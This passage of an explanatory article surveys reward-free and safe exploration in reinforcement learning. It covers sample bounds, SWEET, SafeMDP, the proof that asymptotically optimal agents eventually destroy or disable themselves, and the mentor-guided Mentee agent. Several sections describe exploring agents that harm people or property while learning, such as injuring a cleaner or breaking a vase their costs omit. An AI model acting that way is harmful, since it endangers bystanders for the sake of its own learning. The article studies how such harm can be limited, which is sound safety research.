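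Zhang and colleagues also found that for a single task, their agent has the same guarantee as the ordinary algorithm it is based on, which collects rewards as it learns. They suggest that pursuing rewards during learning may not speed it up and may be needed only to keep cumulative regret low. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later reduced the leading term for a moderate number of fixed reward functions to H³SA/ε², the best possible even for a single reward function.

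### Fewer episodes

Later researchers also found ways to solve the original problem with less exploration. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) removed the separate practice for each state. Its agent keeps an upper bound on how wrong its model could be about the value of any policy under any reward function. The bound for an action in a state combines a term that falls with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action there with the average bound over the states that may follow. In every state the agent takes the action with the largest bound, and it stops exploring when the bound at the start of the episode falls below ε/2. The agent can therefore tell when it has finished, and it can finish early in a building that is easy to learn.

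Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, replaced the many practice runs with a single run under a changing sequence of temporary rewards, then explored with the average of the policies from that run. They also showed that the problem requires about H³S²A/ε² episodes when transition probabilities may differ from step to step, which matches the number needed by an algorithm that Pierre Ménard and colleagues published in 2021.

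The table gives the figures for a small building with 20 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps. The accuracy ε is 0.1, or one per cent of the highest possible score. Because the formulas leave out constants and logarithms, the figures are useful only for comparison.

| Result | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, one known reward | H³SA/ε² | 8 million |
| Minimum, any later reward | H³S²A/ε² | 160 million |
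| First algorithm (2020) | H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε | 64 trillion |
| Adaptive algorithm (2020) | H⁴S²A/ε² | 1.6 billion |
| Single-run algorithm (2026) | H³S²A/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε | 320 million |

Almost all of the 64 trillion comes from the second term, which covers practising how to reach each state. Theorists call it a lower-order term because it matters less as ε shrinks, but here it is the larger of the two until ε falls below 1/40,000. This practice also limits how much a short list of goals reduces the total. For such a list, Ridel and Cohen's guarantee requires H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε episodes. In this building that is 8 million plus 160 million, so the guarantee is only about twice as good as the one for every goal.

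These are worst cases, and an ordinary building may be far easier. But at one episode a minute, 160 million episodes would take about 300 years, so guarantees of this kind are more relevant to a simulator than to a robot that has only a week to explore.

### Too many states to list

A robot with a camera can see far more states than it could list, so an algorithm that needs a number of episodes proportional to S² is useless to it. Researchers often assume a *linear MDP*, in which each state and action has d known numerical features, and both transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of them. States with similar features behave alike, so the robot can predict what will happen in a corridor it has never entered. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for this setting that needs about d³H⁶/ε²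 episodes, however many states there are. Its temporary reward is the agent's uncertainty, which is high for combinations of features the agent has rarely met.

The features have to capture how the environment works. Wang and colleagues show that if only the value of acting optimally is linear in the features, an agent exploring without a reward may need exponentially many episodes, even in a deterministic environment. An agent that knows the reward needs only polynomially many in the same deterministic setting.

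Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, reduced the number of episodes needed for reward-free exploration in linear MDPs to about d²H⁵/ε². They also proved that some linear MDPs require about d²H²/ε² episodes even when the agent knows its reward from the start. The worst-case number of episodes is therefore the same with or without a known reward, apart from powers of H.

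This is consistent with the extra factor of S, even though any finite MDP is also a linear one with SA features, because both results concern worst cases. In the hardest linear MDPs, even an agent that knows its goal has to explore thoroughly, but in a finite MDP with no further structure, such an agent can concentrate on the transitions that lead to high reward. Knowing the goal may therefore still help in a particular building, despite the 2022 result. The later goal must also be linear in the same features. If the features leave out the vase, exploration can't prepare the robot for a job that involves it.

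### Goals chosen after the data

In the lift example, the damaging reward depended on the robot's own data. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, October 2026) examines goals that depend on the agent's own data, for an agent that receives a new goal before every episode. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent scores each action by its expected reward plus the information it expects to gain.

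This way of exploring does badly when there is one fixed goal. The information an agent expects from trying an action again falls as 1/n, where n is the number of past tries, while the error in its estimates falls only as 1/√n. After 100 times as many tries, the error is a tenth of what it was, but the bonus for information is a hundredth. The bonus can become too small to make up for an underestimate of the best action's value, and the agent may then never take that action again. Kandemir and Çelikok fix this by using the square root of the information gain instead. The modified agent learns properly, but its guarantee is no better than that of an agent that simply counts visits.

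The repair is more useful when someone chooses goals based on the agent's data. The paper compares it with Bayes-UCBVI, an algorithm that allows for only as much error as the current goal seems to require. The faulty lift illustrates how this algorithm fails. At first the goal gives a reward of 1 on every floor, so the robot rides the lift 10,000 times. Then the goal changes to give a reward of 1 only on floors where the robot has arrived less often than expected, while staying in the lobby gives a guaranteed 0.48. The true average reward from riding the lift is about 0.5, but the estimate from the data is 0.46. Adding an allowance of 0.01, which is two standard errors for a goal fixed in advance, raises the estimate only to 0.47. The robot therefore stays in the lobby from then on and never collects the data that would correct its estimate. In the general version of this example, the algorithm's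 total loss grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes.

With a suitable starting belief, the repaired agent avoids this, because its allowance covers errors in the whole distribution over floors. This protection can raise its cumulative regret to as much as √S times the level under a fixed goal, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since average regret per episode falls as one over the square root of the number of episodes, the agent may need up to S times as many episodes to reach the same average regret, the same factor that Jin and colleagues found.

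No agent that ignores its earlier goals can do better in the worst case. An agent that treats those goals as evidence can reduce the factor to S^(1/4), because an adversary who chooses goals that exploit the agent's errors also reveals those errors. With 10,000 states, this reduces the factor from 100 to 10. Goals that the adversary fixes before the first episode add no penalty. The proofs of both factors assume that the adversary knows the true transition probabilities and also picks where each episode starts, and the agent that achieves S^(1/4) has to know the adversary's strategy. The lift trap requires much less, because whoever sets the goals needs to know only the agent's own history. An agent that sets its own goals from its data could trap itself in this way.

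An owner may do something similar without meaning any harm. If she studies the robot's map and picks the job that looks easiest, she will tend to pick one whose difficulty the map understates. If she chooses among three jobs that she listed before the robot set out, she only needs a guarantee that covers those three. But a job she thinks of while looking at the map requires a guarantee that covers every goal, which takes more exploration.

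### What the agent is allowed to break

All these methods let the agent try anything. Suppose the agent is a robot, one state is "at the top of the stairs", and one of the four actions is to drive forward. When the robot follows a policy that aims at this state, it drives off the stairs about a quarter of the times it gets there. "Lying damaged at the bottom of the stairs" is a state too, so the algorithm of Jin and colleagues sets a temporary reward for it and trains policies to reach it as reliably as possible. Leaving out insignificant states doesn't help, because only hard-to-reach states count as insignificant, and the bottom of a staircase is easy to reach.

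The bounds apply only to the number of episodes, not to what happens during them. This makes sense only because each episode starts afresh, with any damage undone. Actions can still be irreversible within an episode. In a five-state example that Jin and colleagues use, every state except the first traps the agent until the episode ends. The restart then frees it, so no mistake is permanent. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the assumption that the agent can restart to a 1994 paper by Claude-Nicolas Fiechter, whose agent needed a "restart button", and note that later researchers saw it as a limitation.

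A simulator has a reset button, but in an office someone has to carry the robot back upstairs and buy a new vase, and nobody can undo an injury to a cleaner. The robot's week of exploration is therefore more like the trial with sick patients than the test of face creams, because what happens during the learning matters in itself. So safe versions of reward-free exploration give the agent a cost limit before its first episode.

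## Exploring inside a safety limit

An agent exploring under a safety limit has to judge whether a policy is safe before trying it. Huang and colleagues call this a "mission impossible" for an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings, because it will eventually take an action that turns out to be harmful. Their algorithm, SWEET ("Safe ReWard-frEe ExploraTion"), therefore starts from a baseline policy and departs from it only as far as its data allow.

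### What SWEET starts with

Before the first episode, people give the agent a cost for every action in every state. Costs and rewards are each scaled to total at most 1 per episode. A policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most a threshold τ. Suppose the owner of the office robot assigns a cost of 1 to hitting a person, which also ends the episode, and a cost of 0 to everything else. A policy's expected cost is then the probability that it hits someone during an episode. If she sets τ at 0.10, the robot may run any policy for which that probability is at most 10%. A real owner would want a much lower limit, but 0.10 keeps the arithmetic simple.

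The agent also receives the baseline policy and a safety margin κ, with a guarantee that the baseline's expected cost is at most τ − κ. If the baseline is a patrol route with a collision probability of 0.06, κ is 0.04. Without this margin, the robot could not risk even a small departure from the route.

The robot does not know the transition probabilities. It knows that hitting someone is bad, but not whether it will hit someone if it pushes through the swing door.

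### Which policies count as safe

After each episode, SWEET updates its model of the transition probabilities. It also calculates, for any policy, an upper bound U on how far the model's predictions could be from the truth, whatever the reward or cost function. In the version for a finite list of states, every action carries a bonus that shrinks in proportion to the number of times the robot has tried it. U is four times the square root of the policy's expected total bonus under the model, with the total capped at 1. U is therefore larger for policies that rely on actions the robot has rarely tried.

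With high probability, a policy's true cost is no more than its estimated cost plus U. SWEET allows every policy for which this sum is at most τ, but only once the sum for the baseline has fallen below τ − κ/2 (0.08 in the example). Until then, the model is too inaccurate to use, and the robot repeats its patrol.

Suppose the baseline's estimated cost is 0.06 and its U has fallen to 0.015. The sum is 0.075, so the robot may now consider other policies. A detour through the copying room has an estimated cost of 0.05 and a U of 0.04, for a sum of 0.09, so SWEET admits it. A trip to the plant room has an estimated cost of only 0.01, but its U is 0.30, so SWEET excludes it even though it may well be safer than the detour.

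The robot then runs the admitted policy with the largest U, since its model could be most wrong about that policy. *ActSafe* (2024) uses a similar rule. The new data reduce U for that policy and for others that visit the same places, so more policies become admissible. Exploration ends when the largest U among the admitted policies falls below a stopping threshold.

People supply a reward function only after the robot has finished exploring. They may also supply a new cost function, such as one for blocking the fire exit, and a new limit. Without exploring further, the robot picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated new cost plus U is within the new limit. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every exploration episode stays within the old limit, the final policy stays within the new one, and its reward is within ε of the highest possible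 under the new limit.

### Rare departures from the baseline

The robot can plan for routes that the old limit ruled out but the new limit may permit, because the old limit applies only to an expected cost. Suppose the robot hits someone in half of the episodes in which it goes through the loading bay. It may not take this route every time, but it may take it with probability 1/11 and follow the baseline otherwise. The expected cost is then (10 × 0.06 + 0.5)/11, which is exactly 0.10.

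SWEET thus limits how often the robot takes dangerous routes instead of ruling them out, and its proof relies on this. U is *concave*, which means that a mixture of two policies has a U at least as large as the weighted average of theirs. If the model's predictions about the loading bay were very uncertain, a mixture that sent the robot there one time in eleven would still have a fairly large U, and the robot would still be exploring. So when U is small for every admitted policy, it can't be very large for any other policy.

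The robot can explore places it has never seen much less often. An untried action has a bonus of at least 1, so a policy that takes it with probability γ has a U of at least about 4√γ. If the baseline leaves 0.04 of room under the limit, γ can be at most about one in 10,000. Early on, the robot therefore keeps very close to its patrol route and sees something new only once in thousands of episodes.

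### What safety costs

The title of the paper says that safe exploration needs "nearly no additional" samples. Without a constraint, SWEET needs about HS²A/ε² episodes, which matches the best earlier algorithms once their rewards are scaled in the same way. With a limit during exploration, it needs about

HS²A/Δ² × (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

where Δ is the gap between τ and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. If the final policy must respect a limit too, 1/ε² becomes 1/(ε²Δ′²), where Δ′ is the smallest such gap under any limit that people might impose later.

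The table applies these formulas to the small building from the previous section, at the same accuracy. It assumes that some policy has zero cost, so that Δ and Δ′ both equal the limit, and that κ is four-tenths of the limit. As before, the figures leave out constants and logarithms.

| When a limit applies | Limit of 0.10 | Limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 160 million | 160 million |
| While exploring | 17 billion | 12 trillion |
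| While exploring and afterwards | 1.6 trillion | 16,000 trillion |

The title's claim is therefore true only if the margins are treated as constants. Safety does not change how the number of episodes grows with the size of the building or the accuracy. But costs are never negative, so Δ can't be larger than τ, and the bound rises at least a hundredfold when the owner makes the limit ten times stricter.

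A stricter limit per episode can permit more total harm. A limit of 0.10 over 17 billion episodes permits 1.7 billion expected collisions, while a limit of 0.01 over 12 trillion episodes permits about 120 billion. These bounds are worst cases, and no owner would let a robot explore for nearly that long. But an owner who cares about total harm should limit the total, because a limit per episode does not restrict the number of episodes.

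Some of the extra episodes appear to be unavoidable. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies an agent that knows its reward function from the start. If its final policy is allowed to exceed the limit by ε, the agent needs no more episodes than it would without a limit, apart from logarithmic factors. If the final policy must stay within the limit, the number of episodes rises by a factor of H²/ζ², where ζ is the same gap as Δ, measured on a scale where each step can have a cost of up to 1. In the small building with a limit of 0.10, that factor is 100. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a lower bound with the same dependence on ζ for a learner that can test any action in any state at will, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence in that setting.

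The factor arises because the agent has to aim below the limit to be sure of respecting it. Suppose the best policy uses the whole limit of 0.10, and the only policy with no cost is to stay in the charging dock and get no reward. If the robot's cost estimates could be wrong by 0.001, it has to aim for 0.099. It can do this by staying in the dock in one episode out of a hundred, which loses one per cent of its reward. So to come within one per cent of the best reward, the robot must know its costs to within a tenth of a per cent. This tenfold increase in accuracy takes a hundred times as many episodes.

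### How much the baseline and the cost function do

Huang and colleagues defend the baseline assumption by pointing out that many engineering systems already run on rules or expert-designed controllers that people have checked. Engineers can also train a baseline by imitating an expert, or by adjusting a policy until it meets the safety limit. But adjusting a policy by trial and error is risky, so it requires a simulator or another setting where mistakes do no harm.

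For the office robot, staying in the dock may be enough as a baseline. Its expected cost is zero, which leaves the largest possible margin below the limit. A drone in mid-air or a car on a motorway has no equally simple option. But the robot learns nothing about the corridors while it is docked, so this baseline gives SWEET no information to guide the robot's first trips. The robot tries unknown actions so rarely that the expected cost would stay below the limit even if every one of them ended in a collision, but this does nothing to prevent any particular collision.

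The margin matters more when the robot has too many states to list. SWEET has a second version for this case, in which the robot must also learn which features of its surroundings matter, and this requires taking some actions at random. At two steps of an episode, the algorithm sets the probability of a random action to κ/6 so that these actions cannot use up the margin. As a result, the factor 1/κ², which is 625 when κ is 0.04, multiplies the whole bound. In the version for a finite list, the factor appears only in a term that does not depend on ε.

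Because the robot is given the cost function, it doesn't have to learn from experience what is harmful. It already knows that lying at the bottom of the stairs is harmful, and has to learn only which actions lead there. If it had neither the cost function nor the baseline, it would have to fall down the stairs to learn that falling is harmful.

### Exploring without either

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) analyses such a robot. The agent has no baseline or reward, only a noisy reading of how dangerous a state is when it arrives there. The limit applies to each step instead of each episode. A ten-step episode with a danger level of 0.1 at every step has the same total as one with a level of 1 at a single step and 0 at the rest, but only the second contains a crash. Violation is the sum of the amounts by which individual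 steps exceed the limit, and steps below the limit do not reduce it.

The agent begins by treating everything as safe. When it has enough evidence that a state exceeds the limit, it marks that state as unsafe. Working backwards, it also marks any state from which every action might lead to an unsafe one, such as driving towards a wall too fast to stop. It then explores the most uncertain of the remaining actions.

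The total violation during exploration is at most about S²AH² + √(ST), where T is the number of steps taken. The first term comes from surprises, when an action leads somewhere it has not led before. The agent's plan then no longer protects it, and it may break the limit at every remaining step of that episode. There can be at most S²AH surprises, or 16,000 in the small building, and each can add at most H to the total violation. The second term grows more slowly than T, so the average violation per step falls towards zero. Xiong and colleagues prove that, when the agent is also collecting rewards, any algorithm that performs reasonably well in all environments must incur a violation of about √(ST) in some of them.

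For high accuracy, the agent needs about as many episodes as the unconstrained algorithm of Kaufmann and colleagues on which it is based. The safety requirement therefore adds little to the length of exploration, but it only requires that the agent eventually stop doing harm. This may be acceptable for a robot that bumps its wheels on door frames, but not for one that could injure a cleaner.

### Practising where mistakes do no harm

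When no baseline is available, a "guide" can serve as one. Yang and colleagues have the guide practise where unsafe acts do no damage, then share control with a student that learns the real task. They compared several methods of sharing control, using simulated robots that had to avoid hazards in three layouts. In the most successful method, the student starts each episode, and the guide takes over as soon as the student incurs any cost and keeps control until the episode ends.

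With this arrangement, the robots stayed within the limit throughout training on the real task. The only other method that kept them within it had access to an expert policy already trained for that task. When the guide handed over control gradually on a fixed schedule, the robots were less safe in two of the layouts. When only the guide collected data, the robots were safe, but the student failed to learn a policy that was both safe and effective. The student broke the limit early on when it collected all the data itself. Starting a standard algorithm from a policy trained on the practice task did not make its learning safe either.

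The guide takes over only after something has gone wrong. That works if the limit allows a few small harms per episode, but not if the first harm is a fall down the stairs. The method of Wendl and colleagues hands over control earlier. It adds the harm so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the harm that would follow if the agent took its next action and then switched to the baseline. If the total would reach the limit, the agent switches to the baseline instead of taking that action. This requires the baseline to be safe under every model of the surroundings consistent with what people knew beforehand.

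### Working out which ground is safe

SWEET's robot knows what is harmful but not where its actions lead. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) studies the opposite case. Its rover knows exactly where each move should take it, but not which places are safe. Each place has a safety value, such as the firmness of the ground, and the rover must stay where this value is above a threshold. It can measure the value only where it is, and the readings are noisy. The rover's aim is to find as much safe ground as it can, and it has no reward to pursue.

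The algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that safety values change gradually from place to place, because if they could jump without warning, the rover could not learn anything about the next place from a measurement. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions, to estimate the value at every place from the readings, with a range of uncertainty that is narrow near past measurements and wide elsewhere. It also uses a *Lipschitz constant*, an upper limit on how much the value can change per metre. Suppose the ground must have a firmness of at least 2, a measured spot has a firmness between 4 and 6, and firmness changes by at most 0.5 per metre. Then the rover can know, without leaving the spot, that all the ground within four metres has a firmness of at least 2.

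The rover enters a place only if it judges the place safe, can get there from the area it already knows to be safe, and can return to that area through places it also judges safe. Without the last condition, it could drive safely down into a crater and find every way out too steep to climb. Moldovan and Abbeel also required a way back, but their method has to solve a large optimisation problem at every step. SafeMDP needs much less computation because it works out which places are safe separately from which places are connected.

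To choose where to measure, SafeMDP looks for places where a good reading would prove that some new place is safe. It picks the most uncertain of these, sends the rover there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates its estimates. It stops when the uncertainty at all such places is below ε.

The rover needs only one safe spot to start from, provided it can stay there. If the assumptions about gradual change are correct, then with high probability the rover never enters an unsafe place. Turchetta and colleagues also prove that, after a finite number of measurements, the rover has found all the ground it could safely reach and show to be safe with readings accurate to within ε.

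### The rover on Mars

The researchers tested SafeMDP on a digital model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a height for every square metre. The simulated rover was based on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes up to 30 degrees and drives up to 20 metres before it can receive new instructions. To be cautious, they set the limit at 25 degrees, a climb of about 47 centimetres per metre. The rover started on fairly level ground. One corner had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

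In 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the ground the rover could safely reach, without entering the crater or trying the hill. A version that obeyed the slope limit but ignored the need to return was soon left with no safe path to its next target. A version that ignored the slope limit and a rover that moved at random both crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. A version that followed both safety rules and simply measured the most uncertain safe place stayed safe, but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

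These results show why the rover needs both rules, but the proof does not fully cover the experiment. To make the rover less cautious, the researchers used narrower ranges of uncertainty than the theorem requires. These ranges are meant to keep the rover safe at each measurement, but not over the whole run. The researchers also had to tune their assumptions about how quickly the height of the ground changes. On unfamiliar terrain, someone would have to choose these settings before knowing whether they were right.

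The office robot would have a harder time than the rover. The floor beside a stairwell is level up to the edge, so height readings there don't reveal the drop. If the Lipschitz constant were large enough to allow for such an edge anywhere, the robot could never show that the next patch of floor was safe, so it would not move.

### When the rover slips

SafeMDP checks that the rover has a way back, but assumes that every move will go as planned. A real rover may skid on sand. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to moves with random outcomes, for a robot that explores to reach a given target.

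From each place, the robot must have an action that might take it towards home and cannot take it off safe ground. The algorithm starts with all the places classified as safe and removes any that lack such an action. This may remove a place that others depended on, so it checks the remaining places again and repeats until nothing changes. From any place that remains, the robot will reach home with probability 1, though it may slip many times on the way. It sets out for a new place only if that place and everywhere it might land on the way are among those that remain.

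The researchers tested this in eight simulated landscapes with hazards such as craters and quicksand. On a grid, the robot moved in its chosen direction only 35 per cent of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. It still reached its target in all 80 trials without entering unsafe ground, while an earlier method that did not account for slipping entered unsafe ground in 65 per cent of trials.

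If the robot's position can vary continuously, tracking all the safe places becomes too difficult, so Shinde and colleagues no longer guarantee that it can get home. In this version, the robot broke the safety limit in 6.8 per cent of trials, compared with 49.8 per cent for the earlier method, and reached its target in 70 per cent. In most of the other trials, it stayed safe but did not reach the target. When they let the robot relax its safety estimates each time it ran out of permitted targets, it reached the target in 88 per cent of trials but broke the limit in 9.9 per cent.

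They also used the method for a simulated robot arm that had to push past bottles of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far. The arm broke the limit in 3.6 per cent of 55 trials and reached the other side of the table in 82 per cent. When the bottles' movements were modelled as less predictable, the arm never broke the limit, but it reached the other side in only 76 per cent of trials.

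This robot has to know beforehand how likely each slip is and roughly how quickly safety changes from place to place. SWEET must be given the costs and learns the transition probabilities, while SafeMDP and its extension do the reverse. The agent of Xiong and colleagues learns both, but does harm while learning.

### Harm that nobody listed

All these algorithms protect only against what their cost function or safety measurement covers. The Mars rover measures slopes, so it would drive onto level but dangerously soft sand. The robot arm treats each bottle separately and assumes that collisions between bottles matter little, so it cannot predict that a bottle it pushes will knock over another.

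If the office owner's costs leave out the vase, SWEET may even make the robot more likely to bump into it. When the robot can't tell whether a bumped vase will fall, policies that bump it have a larger U, and SWEET picks the admitted policy with the largest U. A human mentor could step in, but none of these algorithms consults one.

SWEET lets the owner correct her omission after exploration by giving the robot a new cost function that includes the vase. The robot can then find a policy that keeps the vase safe, as long as its states record whether the vase is intact. It can do this because it has learned what happens when a robot bumps into a vase, though it may have broken the owner's vase while learning this.

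## Why an agent that tries everything ends up destroyed or disabled

The safe exploration methods so far mostly start with something that people supply, such as a cost function, a baseline policy or one state known to be safe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that has none of these, is never reset and must learn by trial and error alone. The paper proves that if the agent explores enough to guarantee near-optimal behaviour eventually in any environment it might face, it will almost certainly either destroy itself or lose the ability to. The agent receives a reward at every step but does not know beforehand what earns it, so, like an AI whose goals are not yet fixed, it has to explore without knowing what will matter.

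### Optimal in the long run

The theorem concerns agents that might face any *computable* environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Such an environment need not be an MDP, so what happens next may depend on the whole past.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let V(t) be the total reward the agent can expect from step t onwards, given everything that has happened so far, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V\*(t) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

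V\*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

It eventually does about as well as anything could from where it is. An agent is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if only the average of this gap has to vanish:

(1/t) × Σₖ₌₁ᵗ [V\*(k) − V(k)] → 0 as t → ∞.

It may then keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proposed both definitions. They became important partly because *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) found that other standards were either trivial or depended on an arbitrary choice of starting beliefs.

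Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, however it got there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of an agent that destroys itself on its first step and gets a reward of 0 from then on. It counts as optimal because no policy could do better from that position.

### Agents that meet the standard

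Simple exploration methods meet neither standard. Suppose an agent acts at random with probability 1/t at step t, and a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of random actions at those steps over the agent's whole life is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it may never find out what is behind the door.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter designed and Jan Leike later revised, is weakly asymptotically optimal. It assigns a probability to each possible environment and usually takes the action with the highest expected reward. When it expects a period of exploration to yield more information than a threshold, it spends that period choosing actions for their information gain alone, as knowledge-seeking agents do. The threshold falls over time, so the agent investigates smaller and smaller uncertainties.

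Inq, the "inquisitive" agent of the 2019 paper, is strongly asymptotically optimal, provided it does not become more and more far-sighted over time. It considers expeditions of every length. At each step, it takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with a probability equal to the smaller of 1/(m²(m+1)) and a constant times the expedition's expected information gain. Because it chooses again at every step, it completes any particular three-step expedition with a probability of at most (1/36)³, or about one in 47,000. If it committed to long expeditions, its expected reward would drop sharply each time it started one.

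Inq starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and its probability of exploring falls to zero. It can still explore infinitely often. For example, a probability of 1/t at step t falls to zero, but the expected number of exploratory steps grows without limit.

### Why there is no last attempt

The theorem depends on one assumption about the true environment. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven", and it rules out the agent's value getting arbitrarily close to 1, which would require nearly maximal rewards forever. The robot can still earn a full point occasionally, even infinitely many times.

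Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything. If a situation keeps recurring and a program could recognise it, then with probability 1 the agent will follow each computable policy from that situation infinitely often, for any given number of steps.

Suppose the robot has driven along the edge of the top stair 50 times and never does so again, although it keeps passing the stairs. Now imagine a second building, also computable, that is identical except that the 51st drive along the edge brings maximal rewards forever. Since the robot never makes that drive, it has the same experience and behaves the same way in both buildings. But in the second building, a policy with a value of 1 is available every time the robot passes the stairs, while the robot's own value stays below 1 by some fixed margin, so the robot isn't optimal there. The same argument works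 for any other number of drives, so there can be no last drive.

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to approach optimal performance on average over time, so the argument requires the situation to recur in some fixed share of all steps. If it recurred less often, falling short of optimal in it might not affect the average.

One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might always be missing out.

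### A risk of one in a thousand

Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some computable policy would have a probability of at least ε of causing the event within a fixed number of steps. The agent will follow that policy infinitely often. The probability that the event has not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows. Therefore, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible.

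Suppose each drive along the edge carries a one-in-1,000 risk of a fatal fall. The robot has a 50 per cent chance of surviving 693 drives, a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000, and about a one-in-22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

This depends on the risk staying above some minimum. If the robot became more skilful and halved the risk with every drive, the total risk could never exceed one in 500, and the robot would probably survive forever. An event counts as inaccessible if nothing the agent does could cause it, or if the chance of causing it dwindles in this way.

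The theorem establishes only that destruction either happens or becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues describe the agent in the second case as incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities. They note that staff at psychiatric hospitals know even a pen gives a person the means. They accept that the description does not suit a chess program. It may not suit the office robot either, because gates across the stairs could make a fatal fall impossible and still leave the robot able to do all three jobs.

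It also applies to events other than the agent's destruction. For example, a robot that tries everything will eventually injure a cleaner unless such injuries become inaccessible. An owner who wants the robot never to hurt anyone has to change the building or the robot's body, because nothing the robot learns will make it stop trying everything.

### How the usual assumption hides this

The usual assumption of ergodicity is that the agent can get from any state to any other, so a mistake only loses it time. Suppose the best route earns 0.9 points per step. If the robot falls down the stairs but can get back up within ten steps, it loses at most nine points. If it can never get back up, it loses 900 points over the next 1,000 steps, compared with a robot that stayed upstairs. Yet once it is at the bottom, its gap V\* − V is zero, because nothing it could do there would earn more.

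Researchers who assume ergodicity can overlook the difference between doing as well as possible from the present position and doing as well as was possible from the start, because the two are then nearly the same in the long run. Without ergodicity, an agent can do the first while failing completely at the second. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already pointed out that an asymptotically optimal agent has no incentive to avoid traps and must explore all of them, in case one leads to a large reward.

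Cohen and colleagues compare ergodicity, the assumption that every mistake is reversible, with the common assumption that measurement errors follow a bell curve. Real errors often don't follow one, but algorithms that assume they do usually fail only slightly. An algorithm that assumes ergodicity can fail catastrophically, because it assumes that catastrophes can't happen.

### Letting a mentor explore

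The researchers' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own initiative. At each step, it either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets a mentor choose. It keeps probabilities for which environment it is in and which policy the mentor follows, and it estimates how much it would learn about both if the mentor took over for m steps. The probability that it defers to the mentor is the sum of

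1/(m²(m+1)) × min(1, ηG/m)

over every length m and over periods that began up to m − 1 steps ago. G is the expected information gain from the period and η is a constant that sets how readily Mentee asks. The weights add up to 1. Half the total weight belongs to periods of one step and a sixth to periods of two.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. As with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn. Once little remains, Mentee can accurately predict the results of both its own policy and the mentor's, so it would notice if the mentor's were better and change its behaviour. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the candidates Mentee considers, and that Mentee does not become more and more far-sighted.

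The mentor has to be safe, but doesn't have to be good at the task or recognise every danger, since people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because they would never think of them. If a mentor can reliably spot risky actions, Cohen and colleagues would rather have the mentor step in only to block them.

But Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may drive down the stairs because it wrongly expects a reward at the bottom. This mistake would not count against it under the performance guarantee, which compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from wherever Mentee has ended up. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) criticises guarantees of this form because they allow catastrophic errors as long as the agent does well afterwards.

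### Mentee among the traps

The researchers tested Mentee in simulated 10 by 10 grids containing walls, traps and reward dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent was in its cell. No dispenser was within five moves of the start. Each cell had a 0.2 chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever once the agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

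Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, three asymptotically optimal agents that all explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, because it learned where the dispensers were and went back to them. It deferred to the mentor in about 6.7 per cent of steps. The year before, the researchers had tested Inq in similar grids without traps. Its thorough exploration worked well there, and it beat Thompson sampling in the larger grids.

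The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Mentee could call on a mentor who knew where every trap was. The experiment shows that a safe mentor helps a great deal, but the researchers did not test whether Mentee's elaborate rule for when to ask is better than asking at random in 7 per cent of steps.

### Asking for less

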